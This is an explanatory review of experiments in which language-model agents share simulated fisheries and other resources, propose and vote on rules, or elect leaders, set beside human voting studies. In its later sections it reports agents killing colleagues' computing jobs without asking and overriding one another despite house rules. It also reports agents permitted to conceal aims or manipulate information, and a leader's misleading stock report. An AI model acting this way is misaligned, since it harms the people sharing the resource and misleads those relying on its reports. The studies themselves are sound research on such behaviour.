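# Language-model agents that propose and vote on their own rules in simulated societies

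## Shared resources, and groups that write their own rules

Since 2024, researchers have placed small groups of language models in simulations of fisheries, budgets and towns, given each group a resource to share, and recorded what happened to the resource. Each agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) prompted to act as one member of the group, with its own memory and choices. In the simplest simulations the agents only act and talk, while in others they can also propose rules and vote on which ones will apply to the group. These rules range from catch limits and fines to taxes, constitutions and the removal of a member.

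A group that writes its own rules can pass rules that preserve the shared resource or rules that enrich the majority, or it can pass nothing useful and run out of fish. The experiments test which of these outcomes language-model agents tend toward, and under what procedure. Understanding the results takes some familiarity with the problem the rules have to solve and with how agents fare without rules.

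### The dilemma in numbers

A common-pool resource, or commons, is one that many users can draw on and that shrinks with each unit taken, such as a fishery, a pasture, or an aquifer. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share such a resource will ruin it. Garrido-Merchán (2026) summarizes the reasoning in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*: each user gets the full benefit of an extra withdrawal but bears only a fraction of the resulting loss.

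*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), in which five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 units of fish. Each month the agents take their catch, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to the 100-unit limit. If the lake is full and each agent takes 10 units, the remaining 50 double back to 100, so the agents can repeat the same catch indefinitely.

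If each agent instead takes 15 units a month, the first month's catch is 75, which leaves 25, and the stock doubles to 50. In the second month the agents try to take 75 again and empty the lake. Each ends up with about 25 units, against 120 for a year of taking 10. Cutting back to 10 each in the second month would also empty the lake, since five agents would take all 50 remaining units. They would have to drop to 5 each just to hold the stock at 50, or stop fishing for a month to get it back to 100.

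The table follows the stock before the harvest, after it, and after doubling.

| Month | Each takes 10 | Each takes 11 | Each takes 15 | One agent takes 15 once, otherwise 10 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 → 50 → 100 | 100 → 45 → 90 | 100 → 25 → 50 | 100 → 45 → 90 |
| 2 | 100 → 50 → 100 | 90 → 35 → 70 | 50 → 0 | 90 → 40 → 80 |
| 3 | 100 → 50 → 100 | 70 → 15 → 30 | | 80 → 30 → 60 |
| 4 | 100 → 50 → 100 | 30 → 0 | | 60 → 10 → 20 |
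| 5 | 100 → 50 → 100 | | | 20 → 0 |

In the last column, one agent takes 5 units too many once, everyone then goes back to 10, and the lake still ends up empty in month five. Taking 10 each was safe only at a stock of 100. Piatti and colleagues define the sustainability threshold as the largest total catch *x* for which the regrown stock is no smaller than before, that is, g(h − x) ≥ h, where h is the current stock and g the growth factor. With g = 2, the threshold is half the current stock. A harvest cap (a rule limiting how much each agent may take in one round) therefore has to change with the stock or be low enough to leave a margin.

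An agent gains in the short run by taking 15 units instead of 10. If the other four stay at 10, its extra 5 units lower next month's stock by 10, and its even share of that loss is only 2. Over a whole year, however, the agent loses more than it gains, and Piatti and colleagues point out that even a purely selfish agent has to hold back if it cares about its long-run catch. Agents therefore need foresight and some confidence that the others have it too.

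### What GovSim found

Piatti and colleagues ran the simulation for twelve simulated months at a time. Each month the agents privately submitted their catches, the program executed them simultaneously and published them, and the agents then talked freely in ordinary language. A run ended in collapse if the stock fell below 5. The agents followed an earlier design called "generative agents", in which a model stores what it has seen in a memory and reflects on it before acting again. The instructions avoided priming the agents toward greed or cooperation. Two further scenarios used the same arithmetic but replaced fishing with shepherds sharing a pasture and factory owners polluting a river. In every run of the main test, all five agents used the same underlying model.

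Most groups failed. The best model, GPT-4o, had a survival rate (the share of runs that reach the last round without collapse) of 53.3 percent, or 8 of 15 runs across the three scenarios. Claude 3 Opus survived 7 runs and GPT-4-turbo 6. Most of the smaller models emptied the resource in the first month or two and never completed a run. These models are now several generations old, so the rates are out of date, but the diagnosis of the failures has held up better.

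Survival depended partly on arithmetic and foresight. When the researchers asked each model how much to take, without group discussion, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30 percent of the time. A model's score on this test correlated closely with its survival time in the full simulation (R² = 0.92). Conversation also helped, since removing it raised overuse of the resource by 22 percent in the four most successful models. Just over half of what these agents said was negotiation, and most conversations settled on a limit at or below the sustainable one, so the agents were already making informal rules.

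Nothing forced the agents to keep to the limit, though. In one variation, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish their habits before a newcomer arrived with instructions to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent. In some runs the four persuaded the newcomer to take a modest catch. When that failed, they could only fish less themselves or let the fish stock collapse, because GovSim gave them no way to fine or expel anyone.

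Piatti and colleagues also tried a remedy from moral philosophy called universalization, which means asking before acting what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a one-sentence warning to each agent's memory that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. Average survival rose by four months and the average total catch by 29 units.

### Replications, and the number in the prompt

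In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) reran the fishery three times per model. Their results matched the original pattern and show that universalization can have an abrupt effect.

| Model | Average months survived, plain instructions | With the universalization sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
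| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1 |

The early collapses happen because the agents cannot talk until after the first harvest, and some groups take all the fish in the first month. Mixed groups show the same pattern. A single GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished at first but complied after hearing a proposal of 10 tons each, and all of these groups lasted the year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three survived. With three, the fish were gone after the first month, before the agents could talk.

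Curvo and colleagues also tested a version in which housemates had to clear accumulating trash instead of sharing fish. The mathematics stayed the same, but almost every model now succeeded, including several that had depleted the lake within two months. Some groups discussed taking turns, which never happened in the fishery. The researchers suggest that loss aversion or habits learned from text about household chores could explain the difference. Whatever the reason, results from one framing may not carry over to another.

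The other replications complicate the claim that only large models succeed. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, reproduced the effect of scale among the original models, but found that models trained for step-by-step reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, got a sustainable fishery from a model with only 14 billion parameters. They also tested the parts of the universalization prompt separately and concluded that most of its benefit came from the numerical instruction and little from the moral principle. Prompts that gave explicit numbers consistently beat abstract ethical ones.

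With this remedy, the experimenters calculated a safe catch and told the agents what it was each month, which is most of what a harvest cap does. A self-governing group has to work out that limit itself, agree on it and revise it.

### Newer models without rules

The problem has partly faded on the original lake as models have improved. Two studies from 2026 put newer models in settings that leave less room for error.

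In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a shared electricity reserve and required each to keep its own power supply going. They warned the agents in the prompt that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone, but the agents could not communicate, see one another's withdrawals or make rules. The reserve held up to 60 kilowatt-hours and regrew fastest when half full. The researchers fixed the group's net demand at 11 kilowatt-hours per round and varied only the speed of regrowth. When peak regrowth was 13.75 or 11 kilowatt-hours per round, groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept the reserve essentially healthy. They overdrew it at 10 and did so badly at 9.17, where the average level fell below half full by rounds five to seven of 24.

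The agents could have avoided this despite the scarcity, by switching off flexible demand or contributing more of their daytime surplus. The researchers computed a common policy that sustained the reserve in every condition. More surprisingly, the reserve also lasted when they calculated what users who cared only about their own supply would do, provided those users valued the next round at 95 percent of the present one. At 90 percent, the calculated users depleted the reserve about as deeply as the worst groups of agents did. The agents therefore behaved like impatient users, and hurt themselves along with everyone else. The models were small and cheap and had no record of past rounds beyond the state of the reserve, so the result is probably better evidence about how models restrain themselves without help than about the best that current systems can do.

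The strongest evidence on larger models comes from office work. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 percent of the best possible value as coordinator, 30 percent as a team that could exchange messages, and 7 percent as a team that could not. Agents were also less likely to act in larger teams. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often killed or shrank their colleagues' jobs without asking, but the runs with such interference usually scored higher than the runs without it.

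In a simulated clinic where agents could read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded more often without messaging (81 percent) than with it (69.5 percent). A clear rule helped in another task, where agents competed to get code merged before a deadline. Without the rule, Opus 5 agents reached 81 percent of the best value and Sonnet 5 agents reached 78 percent. With a team lead, a known order of priority and an instruction to drop the last item, both reached 97 percent, which was higher than the coordinator's result. Opus 5 agents who knew only the order did about as well without a lead. However, the researchers wrote the rule, so the agents never had to propose it or persuade the user whose work came last to accept it.

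### Why making rules is a separate question

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics, spent much of her career studying communities that managed shared resources themselves. She found that many real fisheries, forests and irrigation systems had a defined set of users with their own rules, and that some had lasted for centuries. Garrido-Merchán stresses that Hardin's pasture, by contrast, was an open-access resource with no rules and no limit on who could use it.

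Ostrom (2005) separates three levels at which people make choices. At the operational level, they make everyday decisions, such as how many fish to take this month. At the collective-choice level, they decide the rules that govern those decisions, such as a cap of 10 fish or a fine for exceeding it. At the constitutional-choice level, they decide how those rules can change, including who can vote and how many votes a new cap needs. GovSim measures agents at the operational level and includes some informal bargaining.

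Good conduct at one level doesn't imply good conduct at the next. A greedy agent may vote for a strict cap because it restrains the other four, and an agent that fishes modestly may never propose a rule. Rule-making is also a commons problem, because everyone benefits from a good rule but only whoever drafts it does the work, so each member is tempted to leave the drafting to others. The idle agents in the computing-budget teams look a lot like this, although Paliskara and colleagues say only that the pattern is consistent with nobody taking responsibility. An agent that promised in month one to obey a rule may also be strongly tempted to break it in month six, so somebody has to watch for violations and punish them, and both tasks take effort.

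Ostrom condensed her field studies into eight design principles that long-lived institutions tend to share. They include clear boundaries, rules fitted to local conditions, monitors who answer to the users, and sanctions that start small and grow. The principle most relevant to voting experiments is that most of the people affected by a rule can take part in changing it. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* page on her work, this matters in practice because users break rules more often when outsiders or powerful insiders impose them. Ostrom (2009) reported in *Beyond Markets and States* that merely letting human players communicate reduced overharvesting in laboratory experiments. She also ran experiments in which players could adopt fines. All of this evidence comes from people, so researchers would need to test separately whether a language model keeps a rule more faithfully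 because it voted on it.

### The rule-making loop

The simulations that add rule-making share a basic cycle. An agent proposes a rule, and the group votes on whether to adopt it, a step called ratification. If the rule passes, the agents act under it until the next proposal. Four choices by the experimenters affect which outcomes are possible, and two simulations that differ on them can give opposite results with the same model.

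If only one agent can propose rules, and rejecting its proposal means having no rule, it can offer itself 18 fish a month and the other four agents 8 each, which adds up to a sustainable 50. Each of the others would collect 96 fish over a year. If they expect an unregulated lake to collapse in two months and leave them 25 each, accepting makes sense even for a selfish voter. If every agent can propose rules, another agent can counter with 10 each.

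The share of votes needed to pass a rule determines who can be outvoted. Among five agents a simple majority is three, and three agents can award themselves 16 fish each and leave 1 for each of the other two. The total is again 50, so the lake is safe. Requiring unanimity would let either of the other two block that rule, but it would also let any single agent block a cap that would save the lake.

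Once a rule passes, someone or something has to enforce it. If agents only promise to comply, they can vote for a cap and then ignore it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), the laws are executable, so the simulation applies them whatever the agents later choose. *Worse Together* gives an idea of how much enforcement can matter. Its personal-assistant agents, which placed group orders, kept overriding one another despite written house rules against it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honored the user's request in 73 percent of cases, compared with 46 percent in reruns without the software.

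Finally, the experimenters choose what voters see. A ballot can show the current stock, each agent's past catch, the proposer's name, or a forecast of the rule's effects. This choice matters because of Silverio et al.'s finding about numbers in prompts. If the ballot states the sustainable catch, a vote for the right cap may show only that the agent read the number on the ballot.

### Telling the outcomes apart

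Researchers can test whether an agent votes for its own advantage by keeping a rule the same and changing who gains from it. For example, an agent could vote on a rule that gives three agents 16 fish each and two agents 1 each, first as one of the favored three and then as one of the other two. If it votes yes and then no, its vote follows its own share. If it votes no both times, something other than its share explains the vote, perhaps a concern for fairness. A yes vote on a flat cap of 10 fish can't show whether the agent is serving itself, because that cap benefits both the agent and the group. The comparison also needs repeated runs and a control that changes only the agents' names, since a model's answers can shift with wording that has nothing to do with gain. The same swap can test whether an agent proposes different rules when it holds a different position.

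Collective welfare needs to be measured by total yield, survival and equality, because any one of these alone can mislead. GovSim compares the total catch with the sustainable maximum of 600 units over twelve months, records how long the resource lasts, and scores equality as one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. In the replication by Curvo and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini groups scored a perfect 100 on equality because all five agents took 20 fish in the first month, which destroyed the lake. GPT-4o groups survived all twelve months but caught only 59 percent of what they could have. A group that obeyed the 16-and-1 rule would score full marks on yield and survival, but 64 on equality.

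Collapse means that the resource is exhausted or, in simulations where agents can die, that the population is extinct. It is the easiest outcome to detect but reveals the least about motive, so the votes need to be examined separately from the result. For example, if five agents unanimously adopt a cap of 11 and never break it, the lake is still empty in month four.

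## Voting on a shared harvest limit

GovSim groups often agreed on a sensible catch limit through discussion, but they had no formal way to adopt it. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) added one in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Their agents fish a shared lake, and at the end of every round each agent proposes a policy and then votes on the proposals. The researchers chose voting over discussion partly because it takes only two short model calls per agent per round. They also withheld the payoff formulas, so the agents had to learn from experience how much fishing the lake could bear.

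### One round on the lake

Each agent picks an effort level *e* between 0 and 1. Its catch *h* depends on that effort, on the current stock *R* and on a constant for fishing efficiency, α:

h = α × e × R

Each agent eats a fixed amount per round and keeps the rest as wealth. If its wealth falls below zero, it starves. After fishing, agents can fine one another. They then see how much effort some of their peers made and how well those peers did, so they can imitate what seems to work. The round ends with the proposals and the vote. The paper describes punishment as costly to the punisher, but the appendix to Gupta and colleagues' 2025 version lists a penalty of 10 units and a punisher's cost of 0.

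The stock *S* that remains after the harvest then regrows according to the logistic law, a standard model in fisheries economics:

next stock = S + r × S × (1 − S/K)

Here *K* is the lake's capacity and *r* is the growth rate. Regrowth peaks at half capacity, because a nearly empty lake has few fish to breed and a nearly full one has little room for more. With a capacity of 100 and a growth rate of 0.6, a stock of 50 grows by 0.6 × 50 × 0.5 = 15 units a round, so five agents could each take 3 units a round indefinitely.

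| Stock left after the harvest | Regrowth at rate 0.6 | Regrowth at rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 12.6 | 4.2 |
| 50 | 15 | 5 |
| 70 | 12.6 | 4.2 |
| 90 | 5.4 | 1.8 |

A limit on effort is safer for the stock than a fixed limit on fish, because the catch shrinks along with the stock. A group that always makes the same effort takes a constant fraction of the fish in the lake. The two formulas imply that the stock settles at a positive level as long as this fraction stays below r/(1 + r), which is 37.5 percent at a growth rate of 0.6 and 16.7 percent at 0.2. The agents still have to catch enough to eat.

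### The median rule

Gupta and colleagues first tested the design with simple programmed agents that follow formulas instead of using a language model. Each agent proposes a number, and the median of the proposals becomes the limit on each member's catch. If five agents propose 2, 2.5, 3, 4 and 12, the limit is 3, which allows a total catch of 15, exactly the amount that regrows in the example's lake. Using the average, 4.7, would allow a total catch of 23.5.

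The agents that want 4 and 12 can't raise the median above 3 by proposing more. Either could move it only by proposing less than 3, which would lower the limit and leave that agent worse off. No agent has a reason to misstate what it wants, at least if the limit applies to everyone. But a greedy majority can still set the limit too high. If three of the five agents propose 4 or more, the group would be allowed to take at least 20 units, and the lake would shrink.

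In this model even the programmed agents can exceed the limit, because the limit only determines who can be fined. Each agent draws one peer at random, inspects it with some probability, and punishes a violation with some probability. If both probabilities are one half, an agent that overfishes in a group of ten has about a 22 percent chance of a fine each round. With a penalty of 10, its expected loss is about 2.2 units. If the limit is 3 and the agent takes 12, it gains 9 extra units. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on how often the others inspect and punish. When the researchers switched punishment off at round 15, the stock ran down faster.

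### When the limit is a sentence

The language-model agents write their policies in ordinary English. Each agent sees its own current strategy and the group's shared policy, updates its strategy, and proposes a new policy. The prompt for this step is "Propose what the others should do in the community", although the rule binds the proposer too. The agents then vote among the distinct proposals, and the program copies the winning sentence word for word into everyone's instructions for the next round.

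The program doesn't check an agent's catch against that sentence. Each agent reads the policy, chooses its effort, and later decides whether any other agent has broken the policy and deserves a fine. The policy is therefore an advisory norm backed by voluntary punishment, unlike in other simulations, where agents pass catch limits as executable law. Voting on sentences also removes the protection against exaggeration, since a set of sentences has no median. An extreme proposal fails if the other agents vote for something else, but the procedure doesn't pull the result toward the middle.

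### Rich and scarce lakes

The researchers ran seven models on a rich lake (growth rate 0.6) and a scarce one (0.2). They gave each agent either an altruistic starting norm, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", or a selfish one, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". Groups were all altruistic, all selfish or mixed. They ran each combination 10 times, for at most 50 rounds. A run ended when the stock fell below a minimum or the first agent starved, so fishing too little could also end it. Efficiency was the ratio of the catch to the sustainable maximum, as in GovSim, and a value above 1 meant overfishing.

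On the scarce lake, starting with an altruistic norm helped societies of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) last longer. Societies of the smaller models overfished early and collapsed whatever norm they started with. Differences between models were modest, and in pairwise comparisons only Llama-3.3-70B differed significantly from GPT-4o.

The models differed much more clearly on the rich lake. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round cap, especially from selfish starts, and significantly outlasted every other model. Its efficiency leveled off by rounds 15 to 20 and then rose slowly. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds regardless of their starting norm and stayed at a lower efficiency, which the paper interprets as a conservative or altruistic bias. Smaller models often survived longer with selfish starts, because altruistic groups sometimes caught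 too little and starved. The choice of model accounted for 28 percent of the variation in survival time on the rich lake, and the starting mix of altruists for only 2 percent.

Gupta and colleagues also published examples of the policies that agents proposed on the rich lake.

| Round | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Effort of 1.0 for everyone | Effort of 1.0 for everyone |
| 10 | 0.6, with flexibility for agents running short | 0.9 or lower |
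| 20 | 0.6, with the same flexibility | 0.8 or lower |
| 30 | 0.6, plus support for poorer agents | 0.6 or lower |
| 50 | 0.6 to 0.65, with penalties and mandatory support for two named agents | 0.6 or lower |

Both models began by recommending maximum effort and described it as good for the lake. They meant well by the group and were wrong about the fish. DeepSeek-R1 had corrected the error by round 10, while GPT-4o needed until round 30 to reach the same number. (The paper's text describes GPT-4o's effort targets as essentially unchanged, which fits only the later rounds.)

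DeepSeek-R1's later proposals resembled a small welfare state. By round 40 they called for each villager to contribute a share of its wealth to a common pool, and by round 50 they gave priority to agents 0 and 5. These proposals were far from self-serving, and they made sense in a simulation where one death ends the run. But the support policy could not work as written, because the agents could only fish, punish, propose and vote, and had no way to give each other fish.

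### How much the vote contributed

To find out what helped groups survive, Gupta and colleagues removed the vote, the information about peers, or both, in runs with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. The table gives the average number of rounds groups survived across both lakes and all starting norms. The figure for the full version is derived from the reported average of 20.98 over all runs.

| | No vote or shared policy | Vote and shared policy |
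|---|---|---|
| No imitation of peers | 16.2 | 27.1 |
| Imitation of peers | 17.6 | about 23.0 |

Groups with the vote lasted about 11 rounds longer than those without it when agents could not imitate one another, and about 5 rounds longer when they could. The gain varied a lot by model. With the vote alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while the other two models averaged 32.3. Groups with selfish starting norms did best under the vote alone, at 38.2 rounds. The proposed explanation is that imitation destabilizes selfish groups, but the reported test compares selfish groups with other groups that also had only the vote, so it can't show the effect of imitation. Selfish agents may instead have been less likely to starve.

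These comparisons measure the combined effect of voting and the shared policy it produces. Voting puts the same sentence in every agent's instructions, and that sentence might have helped just as much if the program had picked one of the proposals at random. Separating the two effects would require additional groups that receive a policy they had no part in choosing. Survival and efficiency also don't measure whether an agent that voted for an effort of 0.6 kept to it.

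### Human groups under a binding median

Experiments with people test the median rule more cleanly. In Hauser, Rand and colleagues' *Cooperating with the future* (2014), five people shared a pool of 100 units and could each take up to 20. If they took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next group of five. Otherwise, all later groups got nothing. Each group had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another.

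When people chose their own amounts, 68 percent took 10 units or fewer, and the pools still failed. Only 4 of the 18 that continued to a second group had refilled, and no full pool reached the fourth group. When each group instead voted on an amount and everyone received the median vote, all 20 pools lasted to the end of their games.

A simplified calculation shows why the rule matters. Suppose that cooperators always choose 10, everyone else chooses 20, and each person has a 68 percent chance of cooperating. Without a vote, the pool refills only if all five people cooperate, which happens 15 percent of the time. With a median vote, three cooperators are enough, and the chance rises to 81 percent. More people also cooperated under the vote, with 88 percent choosing 10 or less. Hauser and colleagues think this is because many people will hold back if others do, and a binding vote guarantees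 that nobody in the group takes more than they do.

Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, separated the two effects. They used a lower threshold of 40 units and told some participants only that it lay between 30 and 50. They then simulated many groups from the recorded choices. For people who had not voted, they also calculated what would have happened if the median had applied.

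| Share of pools refilled in the simulations | Known threshold | Uncertain threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People choose their own amounts | 19.1% | 8.1% |
| Same choices, with the median applied afterward | 32.8% | 55.8% |
| People vote, knowing that the median applies | 90.3% | 78.3% |

When the threshold was known, most of the improvement came from people choosing differently. The median contributed more of the improvement when the threshold was uncertain, because it canceled out extreme choices.

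The voters in these games had nothing to gain from restraint because only later groups benefited, so a selfish voter would have asked for 20. Gupta and colleagues' agents fish the same lake again next round, so even a selfish agent has a reason for restraint.

### Why an advisory limit can fail

A vote restrains a selfish minority only if members cannot ignore the result. The five agents who voted for a limit of 3 units each, on a lake that holds 65 before the harvest, take 15 in total if the limit is binding. The remaining 50 grows back to 65, and the greedy agent gets 3 like everyone else. If the limit is advisory and the greedy agent takes 12 every round while the other four keep to 3, the group catches 24 per round and the lake is empty in the fifth round.

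Hauser and colleagues tested a partial version of this by binding only three of the five people to the median of their own votes. If those three take 10 units each, 20 are left for the other two, and one of them can use up that remainder by taking the full 20. In simulations built from the participants' choices, 1.5 percent of pools survived 15 generations under partial voting, compared with 84 percent when the vote bound everyone.

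In *Voting, Punishment, and Public Goods*, Kroll, Cherry and Shogren (2007) compared binding and advisory votes using a public goods game, in which players pay into a pool that the experimenter multiplies and shares equally. Each of five students had 10 tokens, and every token paid in returned 0.4 to each member. If all five paid in everything, each earned 20. A student who kept all 10 while the others paid in full earned 26, so after an advisory vote for full payment, a student could still earn more by keeping the tokens.

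Under binding votes, contributions started at about 90 percent of the maximum and reached 100 percent. Under advisory votes, they fell to 23 percent. The students knew what was good for the group, since the proposals that won a majority asked for an average of 45.8 tokens out of 50, but they contributed only 21.2 in those rounds. When the students could pay to fine anyone who ignored the vote, contributions stayed at roughly 80 percent or higher. Gupta and colleagues' lake most resembles this arrangement, so its advisory policies may still work, but they depend on agents choosing to punish.

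DeCaro, Janssen and Lee (2015), in *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate*, ran the control missing from the language-model experiment. Some of their 40 groups voted on a conservation rule, and others received a rule that a voting group had chosen. Half the groups in each condition could fine their members. Cooperation was strongest in groups that had both the vote and the fines, and it continued after the researchers took the fines away. It was weakest where the researchers imposed the rule and allowed fines. In groups that voted but couldn't fine anyone, people whose side had lost the vote plundered the resource. Choosing the rule therefore had its own effect on people's cooperation, but it wasn't enough to make the losing side comply without enforcement.

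A majority can also use a binding vote to favor itself if the rule may treat members differently, as with the 16-and-1 split of the catch. In *Collective Choice in the Commons*, Walker and colleagues (2000) had people propose and vote on rules for allocating a common resource. Both majority and unanimous voting made the groups substantially more efficient than having no vote, but who gained depended on the procedure. Kroll and colleagues note that a bare majority could pass such an unequal split in that design. A median vote on one common limit prevents this because the same limit applies to everyone.

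## Electing a leader who sets the harvest policy

A group can also elect a leader to set the harvest limit. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added candidates and monthly elections to GovSim to create AgentElect. The winner's policy is only advice, as in Gupta and colleagues' lake simulation, because each agent still decides its own catch in private.

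### Candidates with assigned characters

The researchers gave each candidate a character based on social value orientation, a psychological measure of how much weight people give to others' outcomes relative to their own. The measure is an angle. One way to read it is that an agent at angle θ values an outcome at

cos θ × own reward + sin θ × others' average reward

At 0 degrees only the agent's own reward counts, at 45 degrees both count equally, and at 90 degrees only the others' reward counts. Below 0, the agent would give up some of its own reward to make the others worse off. The last column of the table follows from the formula.

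| Character | Angle | Value of 1 ton for the others, in tons of the agent's own catch |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 57.15° to 90° | 1.55 or more |
| Prosocial | 22.45° to 57.15° | 0.41 to 1.55 |
| Individualistic | −12.04° to 22.45° | −0.21 to 0.41 |
| Competitive | −45° to −12.04° | −1 to −0.21 |

Each candidate's prompt states its angle, names its category and describes all four categories, so the models may have responded more to the descriptions than to the angle. Voters have no assigned orientation. A group of eight has four voters and four candidates, who do not vote. Balanced groups have one candidate from each category, while other groups lean toward the altruistic or competitive end of the range.

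Each month, every candidate writes an agenda that covers its principles, its fishing quotas and how it would enforce them. The voters read the agendas in random order, and the candidate with the most votes wins. All eight agents then fish, and the winner writes a report on the harvest and opens a discussion. The cycle repeats monthly until the fish population collapses or six months have passed.

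The lake holds 100 tons, but the remaining stock grows by a random factor between 1 and 3 instead of always doubling. At the average factor of 2, eight agents can each take 6.25 tons from a full lake and it will refill. Several published agendas include a suggested harvest of 5 tons each, which leaves 60 tons. The lake then refills if the factor is at least 1.67, which happens two months in three.

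### Where the headline gains come from

Faulkner and colleagues ran 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including some with groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents. They told the agents to be honest in half the runs and allowed them to conceal their reasoning or manipulate information in the other half. They report that elected leadership raised social welfare (the group's total catch) by 55.4 percent and survival time by 128.6 percent.

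Both figures use leaderless groups as the baseline, where everyone votes but nobody writes an agenda. Groups with one permanent leader are a better comparison for the effect of elections, because that leader also writes an agenda every month. Compared with these groups, the reported gains shrink to 16.7 percent in welfare and 35.5 percent in survival time.

The table shows the published results averaged over all eight combinations of model, group size and honesty instruction. A group that empties the lake in the first month catches 100 tons.

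| Leadership | Average total catch (tons) | Average months survived, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 119.8 | 3.0 |
| Permanent competitive leader | 100.8 | 1.1 |
| Permanent individualistic leader | 140.8 | 2.6 |
| Permanent altruistic leader | 170.1 | 5.3 |
| Permanent prosocial leader | 187.5 | 5.5 |
| Elected leader | 171.5 | 4.7 |

On these averages, groups with elected leaders caught 43 percent more than leaderless groups and lasted 58 percent longer. Both gains are well below the headline figures, even though every combination had the same number of runs. The gain in survival also depended on the model. Leaderless Gemini groups already lasted more than five months, so elections could add little. Leaderless groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents emptied the lake in the first month every time, while those with elected leaders and the honest instruction lasted 5.6 months.

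A stated policy probably explains part of this, because an agenda gives agents a number before the first harvest, when GovSim groups can't yet talk. But the content of the policy also matters, since groups with a permanent competitive leader did worse than groups with no leader. Taken together, groups with the four types of permanent leader caught 25 percent more than leaderless groups. Electing the leader raised the catch by another 14 percent.

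That last step seems to come mostly from avoiding bad leaders. Groups with a permanent prosocial leader caught more than elected groups did on average in seven of the eight combinations. A group that already knows which candidate is prosocial would do better to appoint it, although real groups rarely know this. The comparison is imperfect because elected groups contain four agents with assigned characters and the others contain only one. A better control would keep the same eight agents and pick the winning agenda by lottery.

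Prosocial leaders may not be best in every game. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) describes simulations of Port of Mars, a game in which players balance their own goals against the upkeep of a shared habitat. Groups led by prosocial agents survived less often. One proposed explanation is that these agents already contributed nearly as much as they could, so putting them in charge left little room for improvement. Announcing who the leader was, however, raised survival.

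### Who wins, and what the losers do

In balanced groups, altruistic and prosocial candidates received nearly all the votes, and competitive candidates often got none. GPT-4o voters tended to favor altruists, while GPT-4.1 voters favored prosocial candidates. Individualists had a real chance of winning mainly among Gemini voters, especially when agents were allowed to deceive.

The voters had an easy choice, though. One individualist's agenda listed maximizing its own gain as its first principle and promised to divide the other fishermen so they could not unite against it. Another individualist was allowed to conceal its aims but still told voters that its quota system "appears fair but subtly favors me". Voters cited statements like these when they rejected such candidates. A selfish candidate that copied a fair platform would be a much harder test, but none of the published examples includes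 one.

Losing the election also didn't stop selfish candidates from overfishing. In balanced GPT-4o groups with the honest instruction, competitive candidates caught 11.5 tons a month and individualists 7.3, while the other two types caught about 4.7 each. The agendas included threats of fines and suspensions, but the simulation had no way to apply them. When one prosocial leader asked an individualist why it had taken 10 tons, the individualist answered that it would keep pursuing its own best outcome as long as the rules were loose.

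Candidates who lost the election could also influence the policy. In another discussion, an altruistic leader proposed a quota of 4.1 tons. Jack, which had caught 20 tons the month before, asked for 6, and several other agents took up that number. The leader settled on 5.5. Across the balanced groups, agents referred to competitive candidates in discussion about as often as to prosocial ones, with no statistically significant difference.

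Competitive agents did far more damage as permanent leaders. Depending on the model and setting, they took an average of 23 to 65 tons a month for themselves, and their groups almost always collapsed in the first month.

### What only the leader sees

After each harvest, only the leader sees how much every agent caught and how many fish are left. The others depend on its report when they discuss what to do next. A leader can therefore hide its own overfishing or make its policy look more successful than it was.

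Faulkner and colleagues don't report how often leaders issued misleading reports. They print three reports beside the true figures, and all three list every agent's catch correctly. The misleading one comes from a competitive leader whose group tried to take 144 tons from a lake that held 100. The leader doubled the stock to 200, subtracted the 144 and announced that 56 tons remained, although the lake was empty. The researchers interpret this as false reassurance, but it could also be an arithmetic mistake.

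Catches were smaller when agents were permitted to deceive. In elected groups of eight, the average total fell from 178 to 133 tons with GPT-4.1, from 179 to 168 with GPT-4o and from 213 to 206 with Gemini. Every agent received this permission, so the drop doesn't isolate the harm from leaders' reports.

The checks on a dishonest leader are informal. Rival candidates can challenge it in discussion or in their next agendas, past harvest figures become available in later months, and voters can replace it. These checks all come after the harvest, so they help only if the fish stock has not collapsed by then.

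### A ruler who takes last

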